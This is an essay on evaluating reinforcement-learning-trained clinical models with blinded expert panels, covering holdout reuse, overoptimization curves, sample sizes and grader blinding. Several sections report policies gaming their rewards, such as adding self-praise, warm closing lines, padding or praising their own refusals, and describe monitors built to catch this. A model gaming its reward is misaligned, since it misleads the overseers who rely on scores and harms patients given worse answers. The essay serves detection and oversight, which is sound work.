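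In the original setting, $a$ is the result on the training data, but Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can be used. For the clinical policy, $a$ could come from an automated judge that grades without the rubric. Suppose this judge estimates that the policy beats the baseline in 52%, 66% and 75% of cases at three checkpoints, while the physicians' figures are 50%, 64% and 57%. With a tolerance of 10 points and little noise, the developer would receive "confirmed" twice and then a figure near 57%, a warning that the judge's third estimate is too high. Evaluators can also use a one-sided version that returns a figure only when the judge overestimates the policy's performance.

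Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every reply is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions the analyst may ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them reveal a discrepancy. However, the proof needs far more data than any expert panel could supply. For ten questions, a budget of one discrepancy, accuracy to within 10 points and 95% confidence, its constants require about a million graded cases. Thresholdout may work well with fewer, but the proof would no longer guarantee its accuracy.

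A simpler algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, suits small panels better. It returns only pass or fail and stops after a set number of failures. Because few sequences of results are possible, the developer can adapt to the holdout in only a few ways. With a limit of one failure, the risk of a false alarm at the tenth check is at most 11 times the risk at a single check, however many cases the panel grades.

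Suppose a checkpoint fails if physicians prefer it to the baseline in 36 or fewer of 100 comparisons. A policy as good as the baseline would fail by chance about 0.3% of the time at each look, so its risk of failing at least once in ten looks is below 4%. However, the test would often miss a real decline. A policy that physicians truly preferred in only 40% of cases would fail at a given look only about one time in four.

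Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed their method for machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of 10 points and scores rounded to the nearest 10, the developer would see the physicians' results of 50%, 64% and 57% as 50%, 60% and 60%.

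This protects the holdout because the entrant never sees small fluctuations in the score. Blum and Hardt show that the error in the reported best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas with ordinary leaderboards it can grow with the square root. Again, the formal bound is too loose for a panel. With ten rounds and 100 comparisons, it puts the reported score within about 65 points of the true score on a 100-point scale. Even with 10,000 comparisons, the margin would be about 14 points. If the developer fixes all ten checkpoints before seeing any grades, ordinary statistics gives a margin of about 17 points with 100 comparisons. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the rate at which the error shrinks, but the bound is still too loose for a panel.

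The Ladder also has a drawback specific to this use. It reports only the best result so far, so a fall from 64% to 57% looks the same as no change. The developer would get some warning from seeing the expert score stall while the training reward climbed, but would not know that the policy had become worse. Thresholdout is a better model for a check on reward exploitation because it responds when two measures diverge.

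Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition and found that the ordinary leaderboard had caused little overfitting. They suggest that analysts who only ask whether a new model clearly beats the old one are, in effect, already following the Ladder. But according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for the Ladder's guarantee grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. Three teams at one company that share a panel's questions and discuss the results are much like one entrant with three accounts.

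Competitions also have a stronger reason than expert panels to reuse a holdout, because their labels already exist and scoring another submission takes no extra work. Physicians have to read every new checkpoint's answers whether or not the questions are new, so reusing questions saves only the work of finding cases. The theory applies more directly to held-out criteria such as HealthBench's, which don't need a physician to grade each checkpoint.

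### What separation costs

For a panel that grades a few hundred answers, simple precautions do more than elaborate algorithms. Each has a price.

| Precaution | Leak it limits | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions each round | Training on the test questions or tuning to them | Someone has to find new cases, and their difficulty varies between rounds |
| A second panel for the final verdict | Luck and tuning that build up over earlier rounds | Fewer comparisons in each round |
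| A fixed number of looks | Checking again until a good result appears | The developer cannot follow up a doubtful result at will |
| Pass or fail in place of scores | Tuning to small differences | The developer learns too little to repair the reward |
| Separate teams for writing and grading | Shared habits and blind spots | More experts to recruit, which is hard in a small specialty |

The second panel is usually worth the comparisons it uses. With a budget of 1,000 comparisons over ten rounds, setting aside 200 for the second panel leaves 80 per round instead of 100. The standard error in each round rises from 5 points to 5.6, while the final estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points and no selection bias. The competition that Blum and Hardt studied kept 70% of its test cases for a private ranking that entrants saw only at the end. A developer can also leave all the earlier choices to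 automated judges. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, reserving their human experts for the final evaluation.

Fixing the number of times the developer can check results against the expert grades limits how often it can act on a chance result, though repeated statistical tests still need their own correction. If the training team is to see only whether a checkpoint passed or failed, someone outside the team must hold the scores and comments. That person can release the comments if a checkpoint fails, but those cases then no longer count as held out.

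The held-out graders should be separate from everyone whose judgment shapes the reward, including the people who write reference answers and demonstrations. This helps guard against individual habits, but physicians who trained from the same textbooks may still share an omission. Recruiting graders from another hospital or a neighboring specialty helps more than recruiting different people from the same background, since a nephrologist, for instance, is unlikely to overlook potassium.

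### Acting on a bad grade

A critic could object that paying for expert grades is pointless if they are never allowed to influence training, and that they are no longer held out once they influence it.

The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* answers a version of this objection with a calculation that carries over to expert panels. Suppose only 10% of training runs produce a sound policy, and the other 90% produce one that exploits its reward. The panel passes 90% of sound policies and 10% of exploitative ones. If the developer trains against the panel's verdict, exploitative policies may simply learn to pass, and a passing policy could still have only a 10% chance of being sound. If the developer instead discards each failure and starts an independent run, the chance that the first policy to pass is sound is

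$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

The expert panel makes the same errors whether its grades are used in training or held out. Held-out grades give a better result because no policy has had a chance to learn to exploit those errors.

The calculation depends on generous assumptions. Even then, only 18% of runs would pass, so the developer should expect to train between five and six policies to get one that passes. The essay acknowledges that if 1% of runs were sound, and sound policies were only twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a policy that passed would have a 2% chance of being sound. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that successive runs are not independent, because the same people design them from the same ideas. It also argues that training on a check can be better if it produces enough additional sound models to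 make up for the weaker test, and that a developer should learn from failures instead of blindly trying again.

One way to use an expert panel is to let a bad grade stop a run, after which the developer can read the comments and repair the reward. The questions, grades and comments behind the repair then become development data. They can go into the rubric or even into training, but they can't count toward the next evaluation. New physicians grade the repaired policy on new questions, so the grades that decide whether the repair worked have not influenced training.

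Retiring the data also lets the developer train on what it revealed. Once someone knows that the rubric ignores potassium, adding a potassium criterion to the reward does more good than keeping it in a hidden test. The new questions can then test whether the policy learned the clinical point or only the phrase "monitor potassium." A good question would describe a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis and low potassium. Insulin lowers potassium further, so the physician should correct the low potassium before giving insulin. An answer that starts insulin at once and recommends monitoring potassium later would put the patient at risk but still meet a carelessly written criterion.

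## How often to grade, and how many outputs

A bad grade can help correct a run only if it arrives before the policy has moved far in the wrong direction. Frequent grading shortens the delay, but the panel can then judge only a few outputs each time. With a total of 1,000 comparisons, ten rounds of 100 would each detect a true 60/40 preference over the baseline about half the time. Four rounds of 250 would each detect it about nine times in ten, but a policy that went wrong just after one round could train for another quarter of the run before the next round. The right compromise depends on how quickly quality falls once a policy starts to exploit its reward.

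### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of this. They needed more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, trained GPT-3 policies to maximize a proxy's score, and recorded the gold score along the way. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted well:

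$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and $\alpha$ and \$\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The distance $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

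where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer. To estimate the divergence, the developer lets the trained policy write answers, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the difference. If the two models behave identically, the divergence is 0. At a divergence of 9, where $d = 3$, a typical answer is about $e^9$, or 8,100, times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model.

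The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gain is back to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta} = e\,d^*$. A policy that travels about 2.7 times as far as the peak is therefore no better than the model it started from. Writing the distance as a multiple of the peak distance, $x = d/d^*$, removes both constants:

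$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1 - \log x)$$

At 1.5 times the peak distance the policy has lost 11% of its gain, and at twice the peak distance 39%.

Suppose that physicians' preference for the clinical policy over its baseline peaks at 64%, and that the preference rate rises and falls in proportion to $R$. The rate would be only 1.5 points lower at 1.5 times the peak distance, and would fall to 57% at a little over twice the peak distance. Frequent grading near the peak therefore gains little, because the loss is small and far below what a panel making 100 comparisons could detect.

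Nobody knows in advance where the peak will be, so it makes sense to space the rounds by a constant factor. If each round comes at 1.5 times the distance of the one before, at least one round must fall between 1.5 and 2.25 times the peak distance. In that range, the policy has lost between 11% and 57% of its gain. Seven rounds would cover distances from 1 to 11.

Distance is a better guide to when to grade than the number of training steps. In the experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Either measure would have given the same schedule. But many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, or change the learning rate during the run. Two policies can then be at very different distances after the same number of steps. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty,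 the gold score still depended only on the distance.

A small KL divergence from the initial policy doesn't prove that a policy is safe, however. Gao and colleagues warn that a well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. For example, a policy can learn to end every answer with a sentence of self-praise while its KL divergence barely increases.

Their formula also suggests that training a new reward model on fresh feedback at $k$ equal stages increases the final gain by $\beta d \log k$, if the constants stay the same. Going from five stages to ten adds only as much as going from one to two. The first few repairs to a rubric probably matter most too, although repairing a rubric is not the same as training a new reward model.

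The curve describes policies and reward models from 2022, but there is some evidence that its shape holds more generally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the outputs, the same formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The formula may still fail for today's rubric rewards. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and expected that the laws might break down for stronger ones. The policy that learned to refuse a request and praise its own refusal found a way to manipulate its reward, and a trick that works on nearly every prompt could lower quality much faster than the curve predicts. With a demonstration-derived reward, the critic keeps learning, so there is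 little reason to expect $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to stay constant. The formula is useful for setting a first schedule, but not for predicting when a particular run will peak.

Human graders have found this kind of decline too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying how strongly each optimized the same reward model. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

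In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study, the reward model was trained on labelers' comparisons, yet people could still recognize faults that it rewarded. This is encouraging for expert panels, but the study compared separately trained policies, not successive checkpoints of one run. Its outputs were also easier to grade, since anyone can check a summary against a short post, whereas a wrong treatment plan may look plausible even to a physician.

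### Automated checks that call in the experts

*Rubric Dropout* describes automated checks every 20 training steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran theirs every 25. Physicians could not grade outputs that often. The main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted about 475 steps and took roughly a day and a half, so a new checkpoint was ready in less than two hours. The medical evaluation in *Rubric Dropout* had 1,000 questions, so a check every 20 steps would produce 30,000 answers over 600 steps. Grading them at ten minutes per answer would take 5,000 hours.

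Training can continue while physicians grade a saved checkpoint. If the grades are bad, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, so a late grade wastes computing time but doesn't lose the better model. Choosing which checkpoints to grade without knowing where trouble is likely is still wasteful. In a two-level scheme, automated signals cover every checkpoint, and the developer calls in the panel when a signal indicates a possible problem.

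#### The self-internalization gap

The cheapest of these signals needs no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues call it the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, drew ten answers to each of 300 questions, and computed how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\,\big]$$

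Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. The comparison works because, even before training, the model wrote answers that were good by the rubric's standard when it could see the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model with the rubric scored 0.75 with the reference judges, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without it.

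In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no useful signal of when to stop. In weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of policy, checkpoints chosen by the gap had reference scores at most 0.13% below the peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for those chosen by the training reward. Both losses are small because the reference score fell only slightly after its peak. A developer watching the gap also has to wait a few checkpoints to be sure a peak has passed.

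The main weakness of $\Delta$ is that it cannot reveal gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving to the last checkpoint, although judges without the rubric clearly preferred the base model. If the rubric omits potassium, answers written with the rubric in view will probably omit it too, and the policy will appear to improve as it grows more like them.

#### An agent that reads training logs

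A warning signal is hard to test when nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. Wang and colleagues address this with CHERRL, a training environment that builds a known bias into the reward. One judge scores the answer normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a warm closing phrase or praise for itself. CHERRL logs the two parts separately. The researchers date the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus has pushed the reward well above the normal score and the feature has become common among top-scoring answers.

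Hacking appeared in six of eight training runs of Qwen3-4B, each with a different combination of dataset and bias. On HealthBench, the policy began to exploit the bonus for a warm tone at step 68, but the one for self-praise only at step 460. The policy exploited features earlier if they already tended to occur in good answers, probably because ordinary training reinforced them along with the good content. In five of the six runs with hacking, the feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after hacking began. Any fixed grading schedule is therefore risky, since hacking can begin hundreds of steps earlier or later in the same model on the same data, and an exploit can become well established between two widely spaced rounds of grading.

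Wang and colleagues then built an agent, a language model with analysis tools, to find the onset of hacking from the logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often the shortcut occurs at different steps, and narrows down where the rate began to rise sharply. The best version found hacking in all six runs and missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of the total error came from one run in which the change was so gradual that the reference onset was uncertain by 142 steps.

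Simpler monitors that judged sampled checkpoints one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the score didn't help. A closing line such as "feel free to ask" is harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in most answers. The agent detects this by comparing answers over time, which costs about five cents a run.

The test was favorable to the agent in several ways. Each run had a single injected bias that left visible traces in the wording. A policy that learned to state wrong doses in its usual style would leave much less for the agent to find. The agent also worked from complete logs, whereas a live trigger would have only the steps so far. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a sound run.

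#### Two judges on the same answers

In *Rubric Dropout*, every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger "gold" judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the same answers to held-out questions. On HealthBench-Hard, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

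How the two judges' scores change during training is better evidence of reward exploitation than the size of the gap between them. A gold judge that was always ten points too strict would produce a large gap even if the policy wasn't exploiting the reward, but that strictness could not make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rose. A judge whose errors changed along with the policy could produce a false divergence or hide a real one. Both judges also applied the benchmark's criteria, so their scores could not reveal anything those criteria left out. With one exception, the study used a single training run for each setting.

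The paper's remedy is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. For the larger science policy, leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the drop in gold score from 21.5 points to 16.4. All versions reached similar peaks at about the same time, and the advantage lasted through two passes over the data. A developer who uses this method still has to detect the decline, but has a little more time to do so.

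#### Rounds that do not wait for a trigger

The developer can combine these signals into a single rule, fixed before the run starts. For example, the developer might call the panel if the self-internalization gap or the gold score stays below its best value for three checks in a row while the training reward rises, or if the log-reading agent reports a shortcut. The panel should not be told which signal led to the round, since a physician told to look for self-praise may overlook a wrong dose. The rule should err on the side of calling the panel, because a miss can leave an exploitative policy in training until the end, while a false alarm adds one round of grading.

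But a rubric gap may trigger none of the automated signals, and it is the fault the developer most needs physicians to find. Some rounds should therefore take place regardless of those signals. A simple plan is to divide the expected distance into thirds, hold a round at a random point in each, and hold another at the end. Fixed times would also work, but random ones are less likely to coincide with regular events in training, such as a change of dataset, and nobody can prepare a checkpoint for them.

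If a fault is present for 40% of a run, three rounds at independent random times have a 78% chance of hitting it at least once ($1 - 0.6^3$). These rounds also show how much the trigger misses, which triggered rounds alone cannot do. If physicians find a clear decline in a round that no signal triggered, the developer knows that the signals are inadequate for this policy.

### How many outputs to grade

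In the simplest design, each physician judgment is a win for the policy or for the baseline, and the two are equally good if the true win rate is 50%. To detect a true rate $p$, the number of comparisons needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(0.5\,z_{1-a/2} + z_{1-b}\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

where $a$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm, $b$ the accepted chance of missing a real difference, and each $z$ the matching point of the normal distribution. By convention, $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 20%, which makes the two $z$ values 1.96 and 0.84. For $p = 0.6$, the result is $(0.98 + 0.41)^2 / 0.01$, or 194.

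The table gives the numbers for several questions that a developer might ask. The comparisons all use these conventional settings.

| What the developer wants to detect | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| A 60/40 preference between policy and baseline | 194 |
| A 57/43 preference | about 400 |
| A 55/45 preference | about 780 |
| A fall from 64% to 57% between two checkpoints, each compared with the baseline | about 765 at each checkpoint |
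| The same fall, with the two checkpoints compared directly | about 370 in all |
| At least one case of a 1% exploit, with 95% probability, if graders notice every case | 299 |
| The same, if graders notice half the cases | 598 |

Detecting a preference rate half as far from 50% takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Answers of "no difference" raise the number further, because they don't show which model is better. If physicians choose that option in a fifth of cases, getting 194 decided comparisons takes about 243 in total.

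Showing that a policy has got worse takes many more comparisons than showing that it differs from the baseline, because both win rates are uncertain. Confirming the fall from 64% to 57% would take about 1,530 comparisons, or somewhat fewer if both rounds used the same questions. If physicians compare the two checkpoints directly, about 370 are enough. This assumes that preferences combine the way chess ratings do, so that a checkpoint that beats the baseline 64% of the time would beat one that does so 57% of the time in about 57% of direct comparisons. The fixed baseline is still the best way to follow a trend over months, but once a trigger suggests a decline, the panel should compare the suspect checkpoint with the best earlier one.

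The conventional settings also suit a safety check poorly. They make a missed decline four times as likely as a false alarm, although a missed decline usually does more harm. Suppose the developer tests only for a decline, accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm, and wants a 95% chance of noticing if the policy's win rate has dropped to 40%. This takes about 150 comparisons, fewer than the standard design needs for an 80% chance of noticing the same drop. However, when there has been no decline, one round in five will still lead the developer to investigate one.

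Average preference is a poor way to find rare exploits. If 1% of the policy's answers contain a dangerous trick and the rest are slightly better than before, the win rate may well rise. The question then is whether the sample contains even one bad case. If a share $q$ of outputs is exploitative and graders notice a share $s$ of those, the chance of catching at least one among $n$ outputs is

$$1 - (1 - qs)^n$$

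Setting this to 95% gives the last two rows of the table. At 100 outputs, the chance of catching a 1% exploit is 63% if graders notice every case and 39% if they notice half. If physicians find nothing in 299 outputs, an exploit rate above 1% is unlikely, provided they would have recognized the exploit. The policy could still have a rarer exploit or one they don't recognize. Measuring how often physicians recognize exploits requires a separate test with planted exploits.

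#### Prompts and graders

All of these figures assume that each judgment is independent of the others. In practice, four answers to the same question tend to share a fault, and one physician who likes short answers will favor them all day. If judgments come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments in a group, then $n$ judgments carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

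independent ones. Take 400 comparisons on 100 questions, four for each. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 210. Now suppose that ten physicians make 40 comparisons each. A correlation of just 0.05 within each physician's grades cuts the 400 to about 136, because every physician contributes so many. With twenty physicians making 20 comparisons each, the figure would be about 205.

It is better to ask more questions than to sample more answers to each, and to spread the grading over more physicians. Asking more questions is especially important for catching rare exploits. If a policy goes wrong only for patients with kidney failure, 300 answers to 30 questions may include no such patient. When calculating uncertainty, evaluators should resample whole questions and whole graders, because resampling single judgments would make the result look more precise than it is.

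#### Suspicious outputs

Experts find more exploits if evaluators show them more of the outputs that look suspicious, such as answers on which the two automated judges disagree or whose training reward has jumped since the last checkpoint. The sample then no longer represents the policy's ordinary behavior, but evaluators who know each output's chance of selection can correct for this by weighting each graded output by one divided by that chance.

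Suppose a checkpoint has written 10,000 answers and the automated signals flag 500 of them. Physicians grade 150 flagged answers and find 30 exploits, or 20%. They also grade 150 of the other 9,500 and find one. The raw rate, 31 of 300, is 10.3%, which badly overstates the problem. The weighted estimate is

$$0.05 \times \frac{30}{150} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{150} = 1.6\%$$

A simple random sample of 300 would have contained about five exploits instead of 31, giving the developer much less to learn from. But the single exploit found among the unflagged answers represents about 63 others, and a second would have raised the estimate to 2.3%, so evaluators should always sample unflagged answers too. They should also shuffle the flagged and unflagged answers together so that physicians don't know which are which.

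#### Repeated looks

Ten independent rounds, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% risk of at least one. Clinical trials face a similar problem when researchers check the results before the trial is complete. Many trials use alpha spending, in which researchers fix the total risk in advance and decide how much of it each check may use. A developer could allot 2% to the randomly timed rounds combined, 2% to up to two triggered rounds combined, and 1% to the final round. This keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, even if the rounds share questions or graders.

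A panel can use the same idea to stop early within one round. With 194 comparisons planned, the evaluators might check the results once at the halfway point, allowing a 1% chance of a false positive there and 4% at the end. They would stop at 97 comparisons if either model had won at least 62, and otherwise declare a difference at the end if either had won at least 112. The early check barely reduces sensitivity and can halve the work when a policy has clearly gone wrong.

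Alpha spending works best when the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the grades. Evaluators who want to check after every grade and stop whenever they like can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true win rate. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 194 comparisons, a standard version extends about 11 points either side of the estimate instead of 7, and narrowing it to 7 would take more than twice as many comparisons. Each sequence applies to a single checkpoint. The policy at step 400 is a different model from the one at step 240, so it needs a new sequence with its own share of the total risk.

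## Hiding which model wrote the answer

Evaluators blind the graders by hiding where each answer came from, because physicians who know which answer came from the trained policy may judge it by what they expect training to do. Grading more answers makes the measured win rate more precise, but it can't remove this bias if most of the graders share it.

### What graders must not know

Removing the model's name is not enough, because other facts can also sway a grader. Graders can learn some of these facts even when they don't appear in the answer.

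| If graders know | They may | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | Favor or punish a company, or AI in general | The answer or its file name mentions the maker |
| Which checkpoint wrote it | Expect later answers to be better | Everything in round seven comes from the newest checkpoint |
| How the developer trained it | Look for the faults they associate with that training | The instruction sheet mentions rubrics |
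| What reward it earned | Pull their own grade toward the score | The form asks for written reasons only when the reward is high |
| What the developer hopes or fears | Confirm it and overlook other faults | A call at short notice suggests that an automated signal has raised an alarm |

Before graders agree to take part, they need to know only that the answers come from several sources, some of them human, and that the evaluators will explain the rest when the study ends.

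### How labels change grades

In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), Harasta, Novotná and Savelka gave 75 lawyers and law students two acknowledgements of debt, both written by people. One group saw the shorter document labeled as AI-generated and the longer one as human-crafted, and the other group saw the labels reversed. On a scale of 1 to 5, the documents averaged 4.69 for correctness under the human label and 4.21 under the AI label. Thirty-five participants gave the higher score to the document with the human label, 7 to the one with the AI label, and 33 scored them equally. The labels affected practicing lawyers less than students (lawyers averaged 4.55 under the human label and 4.24 under the AI label), but that difference between the groups could be chance.

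In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, and a full point lower when it was inaccurate. The label's effect was smaller and not statistically significant among physicians from internal and emergency medicine. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, however, physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Because the direction of the bias can vary, evaluators can't measure it once and subtract it from later grades.

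More recent work separates the effect of the label from that of the true author. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) gave 145 medical students 40 practice questions, half written by a neurophysiologist and half by ChatGPT, and mislabelled half of each set. An AI label cut the odds of a higher rating for wording by 43% regardless of who wrote the question, and true authorship made no significant difference. Students are not experts, but this design is better because it shows the label's effect on both good and bad text.

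*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that readers judging literary style chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 61.5% of the time when the label credited a human. That 13.7-point shift is about twice the drop from 64% to 57% that the physicians in the earlier example have to detect.

All of these labels contrast a person with a machine. In a training check, both answers usually come from models, and a label such as "latest checkpoint" or "after training" could distort the result. None of these experiments tested such a label, so it is unknown whether it would raise or lower the grades physicians give the policy.

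Automated judges also need blinding. The 13 models tested in *The human-authorship halo* favored the human label more strongly than people did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) varied only the AI-use statement on 150 conference submissions. All six automated reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work than when it said AI had done none. Disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research did not significantly lower ratings.

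### Running a blind round

A coordinator outside the training team should handle the blinding, because anyone who knows the sources and talks to the graders could accidentally reveal them. The coordinator gives each answer a random code and keeps the only list matching codes to sources until all the grades are in. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* describes a similar separation of roles. A collaborator who neither wrote nor graded the answers used opaque envelopes to decide which physicians would write with AI help, and computer-generated random numbers set the order in which graders saw the versions. A script can replace the envelopes if the training team has no access to its output.

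The coordinator also strips file names, timestamps and sentences in which a model identifies itself. All answers should appear in the same font, with the same display of headings and lists, since graders would soon recognize a model by stray formatting symbols in its answers. The labels should be neutral, such as A and B, and a new coin flip for each pair should decide which answer is A.

Each grader should see the questions in a different order. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026, *Confidence without consensus?*) shuffled 60 research abstracts once and showed them to eight urologists in that same order, so any fatigue or practice effects would have affected the same abstracts for every grader.

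If every pair contains one answer from the newest checkpoint and one from the baseline, graders will soon notice two recurring styles. The coordinator can make this harder by mixing in other pairs. A round with 100 comparisons of policy and baseline might include 30 more, divided equally among three kinds:

- Two answers from the baseline to the same question. Over many rounds, A and B should win equally often, and if they don't, graders favor a position on the screen.
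- An earlier checkpoint against the baseline. Graders can then no longer assume that a late round contains only late answers, and a change in the result for the same old answers shows that the graders' standards have changed.
- A human expert's answer against the baseline. This makes the statement that some sources are human true, and shows how far the baseline is from expert work.

None of the 30 should count toward the policy's win rate. Experts also must not grade their own answers. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the researchers did not let clinicians rate summaries of a record if they had written that record or a summary of it.

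Graders also have to agree not to paste answers into a chatbot. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the source of a text without tools or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. It named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, so a grader who used a chatbot would probably learn the developer but not the checkpoint.

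### Why style still gives the source away

A classifier trained on examples can recognize much finer differences. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained one on replies from five chatbots, and it identified the source of new replies 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It was also 96.8% accurate at separating two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Among four sizes of assistant from the same family, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where chance is 25%. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) also reports that most errors occur between related models.

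A policy is closely related to its baseline, because a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning usually change a model less than the training that makes it an assistant. Neighboring checkpoints may therefore be hard to tell apart, but a grader can easily notice a large change in answer length. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained under their strong judge wrote answers almost three times as long as before.

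People's ability to recognize AI text varies widely. The urologists in the study by Hack and colleagues recognized AI-written abstracts 49.3% of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 56.8% for GPT-5.5, and confident urologists were no more accurate than hesitant ones. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, experienced liver surgeons correctly classified 78.57% of short review articles. Blinding failed most completely in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed telltale sentences, shuffled the answers and labeled them A and B, yet three graders identified between 98.6% and 100% of the answers that GPT-3.5 had written to questions about drugs. Those answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers.

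Human graders therefore seem to do worse than classifiers when texts have a similar layout, and about as well when the differences are obvious. The comparison is rough, because the classifiers and the physicians read different texts, and none of these physicians had to tell a trained policy from its own baseline. Panel members also have more chance to learn to tell the models apart, because a physician who serves for several rounds may read hundreds of answers. The classifier built by Sun and colleagues reached 40.3% accuracy on four models after as few as ten training examples. Replacing part of the panel each round limits this learning, as does keeping the sources secret between rounds, so that graders never find out which guesses were right.

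### Whether to make the answers look alike

Evaluators can also cut or reformat the answers until they look alike. This does little against a classifier. When Sun and colleagues told four models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and a request for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. People may rely more on visible cues. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues edited bullet points and other signs of AI writing out of GPT-4's replies to an advice column. The 43 clinicians who read the edited replies could not tell them from human experts' replies.

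Heavier editing can remove the faults that graders need to see. Suppose the baseline answers the bicarbonate question in 200 words and the policy uses 600, most of them on the causes of acidosis and stock advice to consult a doctor. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes cutting the texts being compared to the same word count, so that a classifier cannot use length to identify the source. Doing this here might cut the dose from the policy's answer. If evaluators deleted the filler instead, physicians would grade a concise answer that the policy never wrote, and might pass a policy whose main fault is padding.

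Blinding only has to stop graders from using an answer's length to guess which model wrote it and letting that guess affect the grade, as when a physician marks an answer down because "the long ones come from the new model". A physician who marks it down because the dose comes after a page of filler is judging the answer itself. The main comparison should therefore leave the wording and length of the answers alone.

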